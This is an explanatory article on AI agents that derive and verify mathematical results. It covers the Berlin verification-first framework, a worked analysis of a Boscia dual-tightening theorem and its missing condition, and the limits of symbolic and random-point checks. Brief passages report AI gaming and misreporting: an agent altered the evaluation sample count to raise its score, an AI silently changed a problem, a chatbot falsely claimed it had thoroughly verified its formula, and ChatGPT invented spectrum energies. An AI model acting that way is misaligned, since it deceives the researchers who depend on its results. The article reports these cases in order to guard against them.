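# AI agents that derive, check and test mathematical results: how verification before experiments catches errors

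## How an agent derives, checks and tests a mathematical result

An AI agent for mathematics is a language model that plans and acts over many steps, running code and editing files, with little human input between steps. Given a research question, it can write a derivation (the steps from assumptions to a formula or theorem), test it by computer, turn it into software and run experiments with that software. During 2026 such systems moved from competition problems to research. Their output reads equally well whether it is right or wrong. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October, about half of them unverified, and within days withdrew three over a sign error and revised fourteen.

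A verification-first workflow is meant to catch such errors early by requiring a derived claim to pass checks before the agent implements it or tests it in experiments. The order matters because experiments are bad at detecting wrong theorems. Code that implements a slightly wrong formula usually runs and often produces plausible numbers.

In March 2026, Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues at the Zuse Institute Berlin described one such workflow in *The Agentic Researcher*, a practical guide with open-source software. They tried it on six projects, three about training and compressing neural networks and three in mathematics. In one of the mathematical projects, the agent's own checks found an inverted bound in its theorem before any experiment ran.

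### The agent and the researcher

A language model only continues text. The software around it, called a harness, makes it an agent. Liu gives the usual definition as "agent = model + harness". The model writes a structured request, for example to run a script. The harness runs the script and adds the output to the model's text, and the model continues from there. So when an agent reports that a formula holds for ten thousand random matrices, the comparison comes from running a program rather than from the model's judgment of the formula. But the model also wrote the program, so the same misunderstanding can affect both the formula and the program.

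A command-line coding agent works in a terminal, inside a project folder. Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta (2026), in *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research*, contrast it with a chatbot, which can suggest a proof but does not run the tests that might refute it. A coding agent can read and edit files, run commands, look at the errors and try again, and it leaves files that a researcher can inspect. Examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode.

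The Berlin framework runs on any of these four and adds no new model, only a file of instructions, record-keeping conventions, and a sandbox (a container that confines the agent to the project folder). Zimmer and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents are enough for research if the workflow is disciplined. Liu, however, finds that general harnesses lose track of the current line of work when several share one session. Kim and colleagues built AutoOPT, a harness solely for finding the fastest gradient-based optimisation methods, because they think a general model cannot reliably reproduce the expertise that problem needs.

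The researcher sets the question and the limits in a set-up dialogue that covers the goal, the measure of success, the constraints and the computing budget. The agent writes the answers into its instruction file. In *Research Agent Instructions*, a copy of the template from a project that adopted it, the researcher also fills in the baseline to beat, the exact command that computes the score, the files the agent must leave alone and the smallest scale at which a result counts. The agent usually also starts with existing material, such as a codebase, some papers and perhaps a half-working method. The researcher can then leave the agent to work for hours, but still has to judge the results and choose the direction.

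Zimmer and colleagues place ways of working with AI on a five-level scale. The scale builds on four roles that Haase and Pokutta proposed for AI in creative work: digital pen, task specialist, assistant and co-creator. Long autonomous sessions with the framework are at Level 4. The longest ran for over twenty hours without human intervention, and the agent spent most of that time waiting for training runs to finish.

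### The loop

Each experiment goes through eight steps: explore, plan, implement, evaluate, analyse, record, commit and iterate. The agent first reads the existing code and notes how it works. It plans the experiment in a written report, starting with the ideas that need the fewest resources, and then makes a small, focused change. After the evaluation, it writes down why it thinks the idea worked or failed and adds the results to the report. It then commits the project to Git, a version-control system, with a message giving the experiment's number and score. The agent repeats this cycle, but under the *Research Agent Instructions* it should move on after three failed variations of the same idea.

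This is a loop for running experiments, and none of its eight steps is to check the derivation. A separate set of rules, which apply throughout, requires that check.

Under those rules, the loop can also produce a proof. One of the Berlin projects concerned the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which minimises a smooth convex function over a convex set by solving a series of linear problems over that set. For a class of sets whose curvature depends on a number p greater than 2, mathematicians had shown that the error after T steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/T^(p/(p−1)), up to a constant (1/T^1.5 for p = 3). Nobody had shown that this guarantee was the best possible.

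The agent first tried and failed to extend a construction from an earlier paper, and recorded the failure. It then worked out formulas for how the algorithm moves on one family of these sets and checked each formula numerically. The computed points alternated in sign and settled onto a simple curve, which suggested a proof strategy. The agent estimated the constants numerically, derived them in closed form, and wrote a proof for p ≥ 3 with more than thirty numerical checks. For p between 2 and 3, the alternation sometimes fails and the proof does not apply. Numerical results suggest the same rate in that range, but the question remains open.

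### Rules that put checking first

The framework has ten general rules, which Zimmer and colleagues call commandments, and extra modules for mathematics and heavy computation. They wrote each rule after seeing an agent fail in a specific way, and worded it so that both the agent and the researcher can tell whether the agent has complied. They can tell with a rule like "Change exactly one variable per experiment", but not with one like "Be rigorous".

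Two rules in the mathematics module set the order of work. First, the agent must write its derivation step by step before it implements anything, link its equations to those in the papers it uses, and search for earlier work in case the method already exists. Second, before it attempts a proof, it must try to break the statement by testing random inputs, boundary cases and every possible case of a small instance. Both rules are based on general reasons rather than specific incidents. If a statement is false, a search tends to find a counterexample before a failed proof reveals the obstruction. If the search finds no counterexample, it often exposes the property that makes the proof work.

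The pruning project shows why a written derivation is worth having. Pruning means deleting weights from a language model to save memory, and the team's method for choosing which weights to delete sometimes failed catastrophically. They gave the agent both the code and the derivation. It found that the mathematics itself was flawed and could not be fixed, so more debugging would not have helped.

The rule "Verify before claiming" arose because an agent would make a slip in a derivation, such as dropping a factor of two, get results that looked reasonable and build its next argument on them. The agent now has to assume a claim is wrong until a script has tested it, for instance by comparing the formula with a brute-force calculation on small instances. Zimmer and colleagues report significant improvements from requiring even numerical checks, but don't quantify them.

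Evaluation in stages guards against running a long full test after every trivial change, and against dropping a good idea because it did nothing on a toy problem. A run of a few seconds shows whether the code works, and a few minutes on a small subset may hint at whether the idea helps, but only the full evaluation supports a conclusion. A related rule bars the agent from altering the test, because one agent had changed the number of evaluation samples to save time, which improved its score.

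Failure on a small case is stronger evidence against a formula than against a method. A theorem about all matrices is false if it fails for one 3×3 matrix, but a method that brings no gain on a small model may still help a large one. In the pruning project, several extensions did nothing for small models but brought improvements of 7–11% on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

The last relevant rule is to record everything, including failures, and to treat any result missing from the report as never obtained. Early agents kept their results only in the context window, the text a model can read at one time, and lost them whenever the harness compressed or cleared it. Each experiment therefore gets its own entry in the report, which also serves as the agent's memory between sessions.

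All of these rules are only text in a prompt, so nothing in the sandbox stops an agent from skipping a check and reporting success. Some newer systems enforce such rules in software. In Danus, a team of agents that Liu describes, the agents that write proofs have no tool for marking a claim as true, and only a separate verifier can do so.

### Numerical checks, symbolic checks and formal proofs

Suppose an agent claims that 1² + 2² + … + n² equals n(n+1)(2n+1)/6 for every whole number n.

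A numerical check puts numbers into the claim and compares the result with an independent calculation. Here the agent could add up the squares directly for every n from 1 to 1,000. If it had mistakenly divided by 3 instead of 6, it would find the error at n = 1, where the formula would give 2 but the sum is 1. Agreement up to 1,000 is good evidence for the formula, but it does not prove that the formula holds at 1,001.

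A symbolic check uses a computer algebra system to manipulate the formula S(n) exactly, with n left as a letter. The system can confirm that S(n) − S(n−1) simplifies to n² for every n. But it confirms only the identity the agent gives it. S(n) + 7 passes the same test, so the agent must also check that S(0) = 0.

For a formal proof, the agent writes both the statement and the argument in a language that a proof assistant, a type of software, can check line by line. Mathematicians working with AI mostly use the proof assistant Lean. A small trusted core of the program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the agent that wrote the proof. The remaining risk is mostly in the statement. Kim and colleagues warn that the formal theorem may make a weaker claim than the sentence in the paper. In AutoOPT, Lean checks the proof, a second program confirms which statements the proof establishes and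 which assumptions it uses, and the human authors then compare the formal theorem with their own wording.

The Berlin framework checks results numerically and symbolically and does not require formal proofs. The wider project behind it, IOL Lab's *Agentic AI in Mathematics*, has three aims, one of which is to automate formalisation in Lean.

### The verification record

When a claim is nontrivial, the agent writes and runs a script to check it, then adds a short verification record to the report. The record contains the claim, the method, the script and the outcome. For example, one project studied GPTQ, a technique that compresses a language model by storing its weights at lower precision. Before running any benchmarks, the agent derived formulas for how rounding errors spread from one column of weights to the next, tested them numerically on matrices of size 32×64 and 32×128, and wrote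 the verification record. The record names the script and shows that all five tests passed, with one known approximation documented.

Each claim also gets one of three grades in the *Research Agent Instructions*. A claim is "verified" if the script passes, "partially verified" if the agent has checked some cases, and "unverified" if no computation supports it. The agent has to label unverified claims in the report and add them to its to-do list.

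A result may be labeled "verified" because a script passed on a few hundred random inputs, which doesn't prove that the result holds for all the others. The choice between "verified" and "partially verified" also depends on which cases the script was meant to cover, and the agent usually decides that. Kim and colleagues recommend finer labels for published claims: human-verified, formally verified, LLM-verified (checked by a language model), numerical evidence, and conjecture. The GPTQ formulas would count as numerical evidence. The entries in the record are therefore more informative than the grade, because an entry such as "32×64" shows how far the test went.

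How much confidence a passing script justifies also depends on the field. According to the *Research Agent Instructions*, claims in probability, optimisation and linear algebra are much better suited to computational checking than claims in abstract algebra or topology, and the agent should adjust its confidence accordingly. The template gives no reason, but one is that a script can generate any number of symmetric matrices and test a statement on each in milliseconds, while there is no comparable way to draw a smooth manifold at random and compute both sides of a claim. Liu adds that some geometric arguments in low-dimensional topology are hard even to write down rigorously.

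However, the name of the field is only a rough guide. The Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, implies that a polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant never sends two points to the same place. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the model Claude Fable 5, announced an explicit map in three variables that meets this condition but does send two points to the same place. Within a day others had verified it in the proof assistant Isabelle. The refutation needed only one map and a finite calculation, whereas a proof would have had to cover infinitely many maps.

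Zimmer and colleagues do not present their checks as a replacement for experts. They write that proofs in ordinary language remain hard to verify and that someone has to go through them by hand. Subtle bugs can invalidate a conclusion even when the code appears to work, and agents still invent references. The researchers who ran the agent have to do most of this checking, partly because outsiders may find its output even harder to assess. The team describes its six case reports as records of progress, not finished papers. In a project on training algorithms for language models, which covered one architecture and one dataset, the team could not guarantee that the agent's combination of techniques was new.

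## Deriving a theorem, and how errors get in

The theorem with the inverted bound came from a project on Boscia, an optimisation solver developed at the same Berlin institute. Boscia already had a rule for narrowing its search by looking at one variable at a time. The agent extended the rule to several variables at once, proved the extension and built it into the solver. The derivation takes a few lines and relies mainly on the fact that a bowl-shaped function lies above its tangents. The published summary of the theorem leaves out a condition, and the agent's numerical checks could not have exposed the omission because of the cases they covered.

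### Branch and bound

Boscia minimises a convex (bowl-shaped) function f under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. One example is choosing how many whole shares to buy for a good return at low risk. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, because 50 yes-or-no variables already have about 10^15 combinations.

Branch and bound avoids most of them. The solver first solves an easier problem, called a relaxation, in which variables may take fractional values. If the answer has x₁ = 0.4, the solver splits the problem into one part with x₁ = 0 and another with x₁ = 1, then does the same within each part. This produces a tree of subproblems, called nodes.

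The solver keeps the best whole-number solution it has found so far, called the incumbent. The incumbent's value is called UB, for upper bound, because the true minimum cannot be higher. For each node, the solver also computes a lower bound, and no solution in that part of the tree can have a value below it. When a node's lower bound is above UB, the solver discards the node and everything below it.

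Boscia gets its lower bounds from the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. Let X be the set of allowed points and x^t the algorithm's current point. The algorithm computes the gradient g, which lists the slope of f in each variable at x^t. It then finds the point v in X where the linear function g·v is smallest, and moves some way towards v. The Frank–Wolfe gap is

γ = g·(x^t − v).

γ is the largest amount by which the tangent plane at x^t drops below f(x^t) anywhere in X. A convex function never falls below its tangent plane, so no point in X has a value lower than f(x^t) − γ. For example, if f(x^t) = 9 and γ = 1, no point in that node has a value below 8, and a solver that has already found a solution of value 7.5 can discard the node.

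Xiao, Hendrych and colleagues (2025) explain in *Boscia.jl* that the bound takes almost no extra computation, because the algorithm has to find v anyway to take its next step. The bound is also valid when the solver stops early with γ still well above zero. Boscia stops early on purpose near the top of the tree, where it accepts rougher solutions to save time.

### From one variable to several

A node that survives may still contain values that the solver can rule out. Suppose a variable xⱼ is at its lower bound ℓⱼ in the relaxed solution and its slope gⱼ is positive. Raising xⱼ then seems to increase the objective by at least gⱼ per unit. If gⱼ is larger than the gap between the node's lower bound and UB, the solver can keep xⱼ at ℓⱼ. This is called dual tightening, and the idea goes back to George Dantzig's early work on linear problems with whole-number variables.

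The distance between the two bounds acts as a budget:

budget = UB − (f(x^t) − γ) = UB − f(x^t) + γ.

In the summary by Zimmer and colleagues, the one-variable rule is that gⱼ(xⱼ − ℓⱼ) cannot exceed this budget for any allowed x with f(x) ≤ UB. The agent saw that the same convexity argument should work for a whole set S of variables at their lower bounds, if one adds up their costs:

Σ gⱼ(xⱼ − ℓⱼ) ≤ UB − f(x^t) + γ, with the sum over all j in S.

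For example, suppose two yes-or-no variables have slopes 3 and 4, and the budget is 5. The one-variable rule excludes nothing, because either variable can change from 0 to 1 within the budget. But changing both would use 7, so the solver can add the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. Such a pairwise conflict arises whenever gᵢ + gⱼ exceeds the budget.

Larger sets can conflict even when no pair does. With three slopes of 2 and the same budget, changing any two variables together uses 4 of the budget, but changing all three would use 6, which exceeds it. The agent proved versions of the rule for pairs and for larger sets.

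### The condition that the proof needs

The proof starts from the tangent plane. For every x in X,

f(x) ≥ f(x^t) + g·(x − x^t).

If x is at least as good as the incumbent, then f(x) ≤ UB, and therefore

g·(x − x^t) ≤ UB − f(x^t).

The left side is a sum over all variables. Those in S are at their lower bounds in x^t, so their part of the sum is Σ gⱼ(xⱼ − ℓⱼ). Moving the other variables to the right gives

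Σ gⱼ(xⱼ − ℓⱼ) ≤ UB − f(x^t) + R, where R = Σ gₖ(x^t − x)ₖ over all k outside S.

The argument so far uses only convexity and holds for any X. The remaining step is to show that R is at most γ. γ is the largest value that a similar sum can take over X, but that sum includes every variable, while R leaves out those in S.

One can relate R to γ by taking x and resetting every variable in S to its lower bound. The new point, x′, differs from x^t only outside S, so R equals g·(x^t − x′). If x′ is in X, R cannot exceed γ, because γ is the maximum of this quantity over X. The argument fails if x′ is not in X.

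The proof therefore requires that resetting the variables in S never leads out of X. A box, in which each variable has its own range and there are no other constraints, always meets this condition. So does a shopping list with a spending limit, because buying less of something never breaks the limit.

The condition fails when variables have to add up to a fixed total. If a nurse must work exactly one of five shifts, setting the assigned shift's variable to 0 leaves the nurse with no shift. The condition also fails for the Birkhoff polytope, one of the sets that Boscia supports. This set consists of square tables of nonnegative numbers in which every row and column adds up to 1, so if a single entry is lowered, its row and column no longer add up to 1.

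A two-variable example shows that the inequality itself can then be false. (This and the other small examples below are original calculations and do not come from the papers.) Let x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and minimise f = 10x₁ + 11x₂. The optimum is (1, 0), with value 10. Suppose the solver is at x^t = (0, 1), which is also its incumbent, so UB = 11. The tangent plane predicts a drop from 11 to 10, so γ = 1 and the budget is 11 − 11 + 1 = 1. The inequality for x₁ is then

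10x₁ ≤ 1.

A solver that applied it would fix x₁ at 0 and exclude the optimum. The inequality includes the increase of 10 in the objective from raising x₁ but omits the decrease of 11 from the drop in x₂ that the constraint forces. In the proof, resetting x₁ to 0 turns (1, 0) into (0, 0), whose entries do not add up to 1 as the constraint requires.

Rewriting the objective can also change what the inequality excludes. Since x₁ + x₂ = 1, the function 10 + x₂ equals f at every allowed point. The gap is still 1, but the slope in x₁ is now 0, and the inequality excludes nothing.

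One might object that (0, 1) is a poor stopping point and that the solver should have kept going. But the same failure can happen when the relaxation is solved exactly. Take three nonnegative variables that add up to 1 and minimise

f = 11x₁ + 10x₂ + 10x₃ + 4(x₂ − x₃)².

The three whole-number solutions have values 11, 14 and 14, so the best is (1, 0, 0). If Frank–Wolfe starts at (0, 1, 0) and always chooses the best step length, it reaches (0, ½, ½) in one step. There f = 10 and γ = 0, so this point is the exact solution of the relaxation. The starting point gives UB = 14, and the budget is 4. The slope of x₁ is 11, so the inequality again excludes the optimum.

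### Boscia's original theorem

The one-variable theorem in Hendrych, Troppens and colleagues (2022), *Convex mixed-integer optimization with Frank-Wolfe methods*, avoids this problem. Zimmer and colleagues cite it as Theorem 3, but it is Theorem 1 in the preprint. Instead of γ, the preprint uses a "masked" gap, the maximum over X of the sum that leaves out variable j. In the derivation above, this is the largest value that R can take when S contains only j. No reset is necessary, and the theorem holds for coupled variables too.

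In the two-variable example, the masked gap is 11 because x₂ can fall from 1 to 0. The rule would exclude x₁ = 1 only if 10 were greater than 0 + 11, so it keeps the optimum. In the three-variable example, the masked gap is 10, and the rule again keeps the optimum because 11 is less than 4 + 10.

When gⱼ is not negative, the masked gap is at least as large as γ, and for a box the two are equal. Replacing the masked gap with γ therefore never weakens the rule, but for coupled variables it can make the rule too strong. The replacement is also tempting in practice because the solver already has γ, whereas each masked gap takes another linear minimisation over X. Applying the rule to pairs of variables can require many of these minimisations, since a problem with 300 variables, the size of the largest in the Boscia project, has 44,850 pairs.

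Hendrych and colleagues also require gⱼ to be nonnegative. This makes no difference for conflicts between yes-or-no variables, but it matters when a variable can rise by more than 1. Suppose two variables have slopes 5 and −1 and the budget is 3. Raising each by 1 gives a total of 4, which is over the budget. Both can still rise, because raising the first by 1 and the second by 2 gives a total of only 3.

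So the case report's summary does omit a condition. Zimmer and colleagues state the inequality for a general polytope (a bounded region with flat sides) and use the ordinary gap, both for one variable and for sets of variables. The two-variable example refutes the inequality in that form. A simple repair is to limit the theorem to sets in which the reset is always possible. Another is to use a masked gap that leaves out every variable in S, which gives a valid inequality for any X.

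The omission may be only in the summary, because the paper does not print the agent's full theorem or proof. The solver's code could still be correct even if the theorem is not. A screenshot from the agent's report shows the budget with γ multiplied by a factor τ, which the paper does not define, so the exact rule in the code is unclear. In the experiments, the solver found the same optimal values with and without the new rule on all 33 test problems, including some with coupled variables. This is some evidence against a serious fault, though a wrong exclusion changes the final value only if it removes every optimal solution before the solver finds one.

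### The inverted bound

The error that the agent's checks caught was in the rule for variables at their upper bounds. This rule is a mirror image of the one above. If xⱼ is at its upper bound uⱼ and its slope is negative, lowering it costs −gⱼ per unit. For a set S of such variables, and under the matching reset condition,

Σ (−gⱼ)(uⱼ − xⱼ) ≤ UB − f(x^t) + γ.

Suppose two yes-or-no variables, x₁ and x₂, are both 1, and lowering both to 0 would exceed the budget. At least one must then stay at 1, which gives the "at-least" constraint x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.

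In its first derivation, the agent inverted the bound in this constraint. According to Zimmer and colleagues, this error would have made the solver fix variables at their upper bounds too aggressively. They do not print the faulty formula, so the following example reconstructs what such an error could look like.

Let x₁ and x₂ each be 0 or 1, and minimise f = −3x₁ − 3x₂. The relaxed solution is x^t = (1, 1), where f = −6 and γ = 0. With UB = −2, the budget is −2 + 6 + 0 = 4. Lowering one variable costs 3, which is affordable, but lowering both costs 6. The correct constraint is therefore x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. If the agent had confused "at least one must stay" with "none may leave", it would have written x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2. Listing all four points reveals the mistake:

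| Point | Value of f | Within UB = −2? | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | No | removes it | removes it |
| (1, 0) | −3 | Yes | keeps it | removes it |
| (0, 1) | −3 | Yes | keeps it | removes it |
| (1, 1) | −6 | Yes | keeps it | keeps it |

A constraint of this kind may remove only points whose value is above UB. The faulty version also removes (1, 0) and (0, 1).

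It does keep the optimum, (1, 1), so a solver with this error would return the right answer here and might look better because it searched less. A benchmark made up of such problems would favor solvers with the error.

On other problems the same error gives a wrong answer. Add a third yes-or-no variable and minimise

f = −3x₁ − 3x₂ + 4(x₂ + 2x₃ − 2)².

The relaxed solution is now (1, 1, ½), again with f = −6 and γ = 0. The point (1, 1, 0) gives UB = −2, so the budget is still 4 and the slopes of x₁ and x₂ are still −3. The best whole-number solution is (1, 0, 1), with value −3. The correct constraint keeps it, but x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2 removes it, so the solver would report −2 as the optimum. Whether an experiment exposes the error therefore depends on which problems the researchers happen to include.

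The agent checked the derivation before writing any solver code. It ran 2,387 symbolic checks with Symbolics.jl, a computer algebra package for the programming language Julia. A separate script ran 487 numerical checks on small instances by exhaustive enumeration. Zimmer and colleagues credit the checks as a whole with catching the inverted bound but do not report which one failed first.

### Why more of the same checks would not have helped

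The kind of instance checked is more informative than the number of checks. The enumeration script went through "all 2^n feasible points" of each small instance. Since n yes-or-no variables have exactly 2^n combinations, every combination was feasible and no constraint linked the variables. The feasible points were all the corners of an n-dimensional cube.

On a full cube, resetting a variable from 1 to 0 always leads to another corner. The condition missing from the summary therefore always holds, and so does the inequality. The script could have tested millions of cubes with random objectives without finding a counterexample.

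A much smaller test on a different set would have exposed the problem. The example with x₁ + x₂ = 1 has only two whole-number points, and checking both shows that the inequality removes the better one. To look for this problem systematically, the script could have generated sets in which exactly k of n variables must equal 1, or small Birkhoff polytopes.

Symbolic checks can also miss the condition if they only rearrange the formulas for the slopes, the gap and the budget, because that doesn't test whether the reset point belongs to X. The algebra in the proof is correct for every set, and only the step from R to γ depends on X.

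### Other kinds of derivation error

The simplest errors are wrong signs and missing factors, such as the factor of two that led the Berlin team to require verification scripts. These are usually easy to detect if the test includes a case where the wrong term changes the result. If an agent wrote −γ instead of +γ in the budget, testing the rule only at exact solutions of the relaxation would miss the error, because γ is 0 there and both versions agree.

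The correct and wrong-sign rules give different results from a rougher starting point. Take f = 2x₁ − 3x₂ with each variable 0 or 1, x^t = (0, 0) and UB = 0. The gap is 3, so the correct rule is 2x₁ ≤ 3, which excludes neither value of x₁. With the wrong sign, the rule becomes 2x₁ ≤ −3, which excludes both.

Notation can cause similar slips when an agent combines results from several papers. In the Boscia case report, g is the gradient and γ is the gap. Xiao and colleagues, writing about the same solver, use g for the gap and γ for the length of a step. An agent that copies a formula without its definitions can put a step length where the gap should be. The Berlin rules for mathematics require the agent to define every symbol before using it, including its range and whether it is a number, a vector or a matrix. They also call for exact indices, such as Gⱼⱼ rather than Gⱼ for a diagonal entry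 of a matrix.

Conventions can differ even when the symbols match. In another of the Berlin projects, the agent studied equations for an electrical network with seven connected points and looked for settings with as many real solutions as possible. Before searching, it had to check its program by reproducing the counts in an earlier paper. This took several rounds because the program had to match that paper's treatment of symmetry, choice of parameters and way of counting solutions. If one program counts a solution and its mirror image separately and another counts the pair once, their totals differ by a factor of two even though neither contains an algebra mistake.

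False analogies are harder to notice, because each step resembles one that is valid elsewhere. Using γ for coupled variables would be one such error, since the argument is sound for a box. The MechMath project reported a false analogy involving soft-O notation, a shorthand for growth rates that ignores logarithmic factors. The notation is easy to misuse. For example, a product of three logarithmic factors can still be ignored, but a product of log n of them is (log n)^(log n), which eventually outgrows every fixed power of n.

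An agent can also discover that an analogy fails. Strongly convex sets can be built by intersecting shifted balls, but in the Frank–Wolfe project the agent found no direct counterpart of this construction for the sets it was studying. If it had assumed that one existed, the rest of the proof might have looked convincing.

In some cases the proof is correct but establishes a different result from the one requested. The QED project reported that an AI had changed the problem without saying so. With dual tightening, an agent could prove the inequality for a box and present it as a theorem about all polytopes. Checking the proof line by line would not reveal the change, so a reviewer would have to compare the proof's assumptions with those in the original question.

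Vague instructions can lead to wrong assumptions in the same way. An October 2026 report on AI-assisted work in quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the force that binds quarks, describes few slips in algebra but wrong assumptions by the AI where its instructions were vague. One report from one field does not show that algebra errors have become rare in general, but it does suggest that researchers should spell out their assumptions as carefully as they check the formulas. For the Boscia theorem, it would have helped to ask the agent which sets X the inequality covers and to have it test at least one set in which the variables must add up to a fixed total.

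## What symbolic checks establish

A symbolic check confirms only the identity an agent gives it, under the assumptions the agent declares. How much a passed check establishes therefore depends on how the agent turned its derivation into a test.

### From a line of algebra to a test

Suppose an agent needs the slope of f(x) = (ax − b)² and writes

f′(x) = a(ax − b).

It can check this line with SymPy, a free computer algebra library for Python. It first declares x, a and b as symbols for real numbers. Next it has SymPy differentiate f and subtracts its own formula from the result. It then asks SymPy to simplify the difference, and finally tests whether the answer is zero. Here the difference is

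2a(ax − b) − a(ax − b) = a(ax − b).

This is not zero, and what remains is a copy of the agent's own formula, so the formula lacks a factor of two.

An experiment could easily miss this error. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves x against the slope, would still head in the right direction, with steps half as long. But the same error can make a solver like Boscia discard the best solution. For example, if a = 1, b = 3, x lies between 0 and 1, and the solver stops early at x = 0, then f = 9, the slope is −6 and the gap is 6. The lower bound is therefore 9 − 6 = 3, which is below the true minimum of 4 at x = 1. With the halved slope, the gap is 3 and the lower bound is 9 − 3 = 6. A solver that already had a solution of value 5 would discard the node and never find the better solution.

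When two expressions that should be equal are not, their difference often points to the mistake. If a term T has the wrong sign, the difference is T − (−T) = 2T. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (Padhi, 2026) describes a sign error that corrupted two days of output during two months of work with Anthropic's Claude. The error was discovered when the discrepancy turned out to be exactly twice a known boundary term.

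The test works only if the two sides are derived separately. If the agent supplied both, it might repeat its mistake. *HELIOS* (Huang, 2026) describes an agent that plans spacecraft trajectories. The language model writes a function H and derives from it the equations for the costates, auxiliary variables that help determine the best path. SymPy then computes −∂H/∂x and compares the result with the model's equations. If the two disagree, the model gets the error message and up to three rounds to repair its equations. This can catch a wrong derivative but not a wrong H, because both sides start from H.

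A formula still needs to be tested even when a model's output describes it as checked. Bui-Thanh (2026), in *The AI Research Assistant*, asked a chatbot for the general formula for integrating by parts n times. The chatbot's reply described a "thorough verification", but its formula was missing factorials. The correct formula divides the leading parts of the boundary terms by 1!, 2!, 3! and so on. Without those factorials, the first term would still be right and the second would be off by a factor of two, so a symbolic test would have to go past n = 1 to catch the error.

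### When the difference does not simplify to zero

If the system returns zero, the identity holds under the declared assumptions, barring a bug in the software or the script. Any other answer is harder to interpret. The expression

√(3 + 2√2) − 1 − √2

equals zero, because (1 + √2)² = 3 + 2√2. A simplifier that does not try the right rewriting will return it unchanged, and an agent that takes this as a refutation will throw away a correct formula.

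Better software can reduce this problem but not remove it. In 1968 Daniel Richardson proved that no algorithm can decide, for every expression in a certain class, whether it is zero for all x. The class consists of expressions built from x, the rational numbers, π and ln 2, using addition, subtraction, multiplication, composition and the sine, exponential and absolute-value functions. A particular identity may still be easy to prove, but any program that never gives a wrong answer will give no answer for some expressions.

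Narrower classes of expressions do have a complete test for whether an expression is zero. For a polynomial with rational coefficients, the system multiplies everything out, collects like terms and checks whether every coefficient is zero. For a quotient of two polynomials, it applies the same test to the numerator.

An agent can therefore sometimes complete a check that had timed out by changing variables. In *SolutionsX*, Dimitrov (2026) had a coding agent reproduce a published black-hole solution using a package for Mathematica, a commercial computer algebra system. The agent tried to confirm in three ways that the solution satisfied Maxwell's equations, and each attempt exceeded a 110-second time limit. Dimitrov then suggested replacing the angle θ with a variable x, where cos θ = −x. This turned all the functions in the metric (the formula for distances in spacetime) into quotients of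 polynomials, and the check took a tenth of a second.

When simplification takes too long, HELIOS skips the check and moves on to writing code. Huang gives the solar sail as an example, because its equations involve deeply nested derivatives. So the derivations with the most room for error may get no check. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) takes a more sensible approach, instructing the agent to switch to a lighter check if a factorisation crashes or times out. HELIOS could put random numbers into both formulas, since the slow step is simplification, not differentiation. A clear difference at a single valid point proves that the formulas differ.

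Another fallback is a second language model. In the physics benchmark *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026), SymPy first compares each answer with the reference. If that comparison fails or is inconclusive, a language model grades the answer. This helps keep correct answers in an unusual form from being marked wrong, but their grades then come from the model instead of computer algebra.

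### Testing at random points

For polynomials, one can calculate how likely a random test is to miss an error. Let P be the difference between the two sides of a claimed identity. If the claim is wrong, P is not the zero polynomial. Let d be its degree, the largest sum of exponents in any term. Now pick a value for each variable independently and uniformly from a finite set S of numbers. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma gives

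Pr[P = 0 at the chosen point] ≤ d/|S|,

where |S| is the number of elements in S.

A nonzero polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d roots, so at most d of the values in S can make a test miss the error. The probability of a miss is therefore at most d/|S|, and the same bound holds for any number of variables. For d = 10 and |S| = 10⁶, one exact test misses an error with probability at most 1 in 100,000, and two independent tests both miss it with probability at most 1 in ten billion.

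The set S has to be large compared with the degree. If S contains only 0 and 1, then x² and x agree at every point in S, although they are different polynomials. The arithmetic also has to be exact. A script that uses rounded decimals and treats anything below 10⁻⁹ as zero will miss an extra term of 10⁻¹²x at ordinary values of x. The lemma does not cover expressions with sines or exponentials. A random test may still be useful for these, but it does not carry the lemma's guarantee.

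The probability that a formula is wrong after passing also depends on how often the agent's formulas are wrong to begin with, so the bound alone does not determine it.

### Steps that are not identities

Many steps in a derivation are not equations between formulas. An agent can't verify the inequality x² + y² ≥ 2xy, for example, by checking that the difference of the two sides is zero. It can instead write the difference as (x − y)², which the system can confirm, and add that squares are never negative. An algorithm exists that always gives an answer for polynomial inequalities over the real numbers, but the computation it needs rises steeply with the number of variables. No such algorithm exists for the expressions in Richardson's theorem.

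Roots and logarithms require a choice of branch. The formula √(x²) = x holds for x ≥ 0 but fails at x = −3, where the left side is 3. If the agent declares x positive, the algebra system correctly simplifies √(x²) − x to zero. But the derivation is wrong if it later uses the formula for a negative x, and nobody will notice the error unless the verification record includes the declaration.

A derivation can go wrong when it takes a limit, even if each formula is correct. For every whole number n ≥ 1, the integral of n·xⁿ⁻¹ from 0 to 1 is 1. As n grows, the function tends to 0 at every x with 0 ≤ x < 1, so an agent that takes the limit before integrating gets 0, while the limit of the integrals is 1. Checking the integral for a general n does not test whether the limit and the integral can be swapped.

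Checking a claim to have found all the solutions, or the only one, takes more than substitution. In a problem from *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026), the correct values of a parameter a were 0 and 2, but the agent found only a = 2. Substituting 2 into the condition confirmed that value, but the check never tested 0 because the agent hadn't proposed it. The omission shows up if a script solves the equation with SymPy and compares the solutions with the agent's.

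In *Bethe Ansatz with a Large Language Model*, Pozsgay and Vona (2026) asked ChatGPT to solve three models of interacting quantum spins with the Bethe Ansatz, which starts from a guess about the form of the solution. ChatGPT sometimes extended equations derived for two particles to any number of particles without checking that the guess still worked. Comparing its results with energies computed directly from the model revealed this error, which a symbolic check of the two-particle equations could not have done. ChatGPT then corrected its approach. But when it ran the comparison itself, it sometimes invented energies that were not in the spectrum, so the researchers moved the calculation to a separate program.

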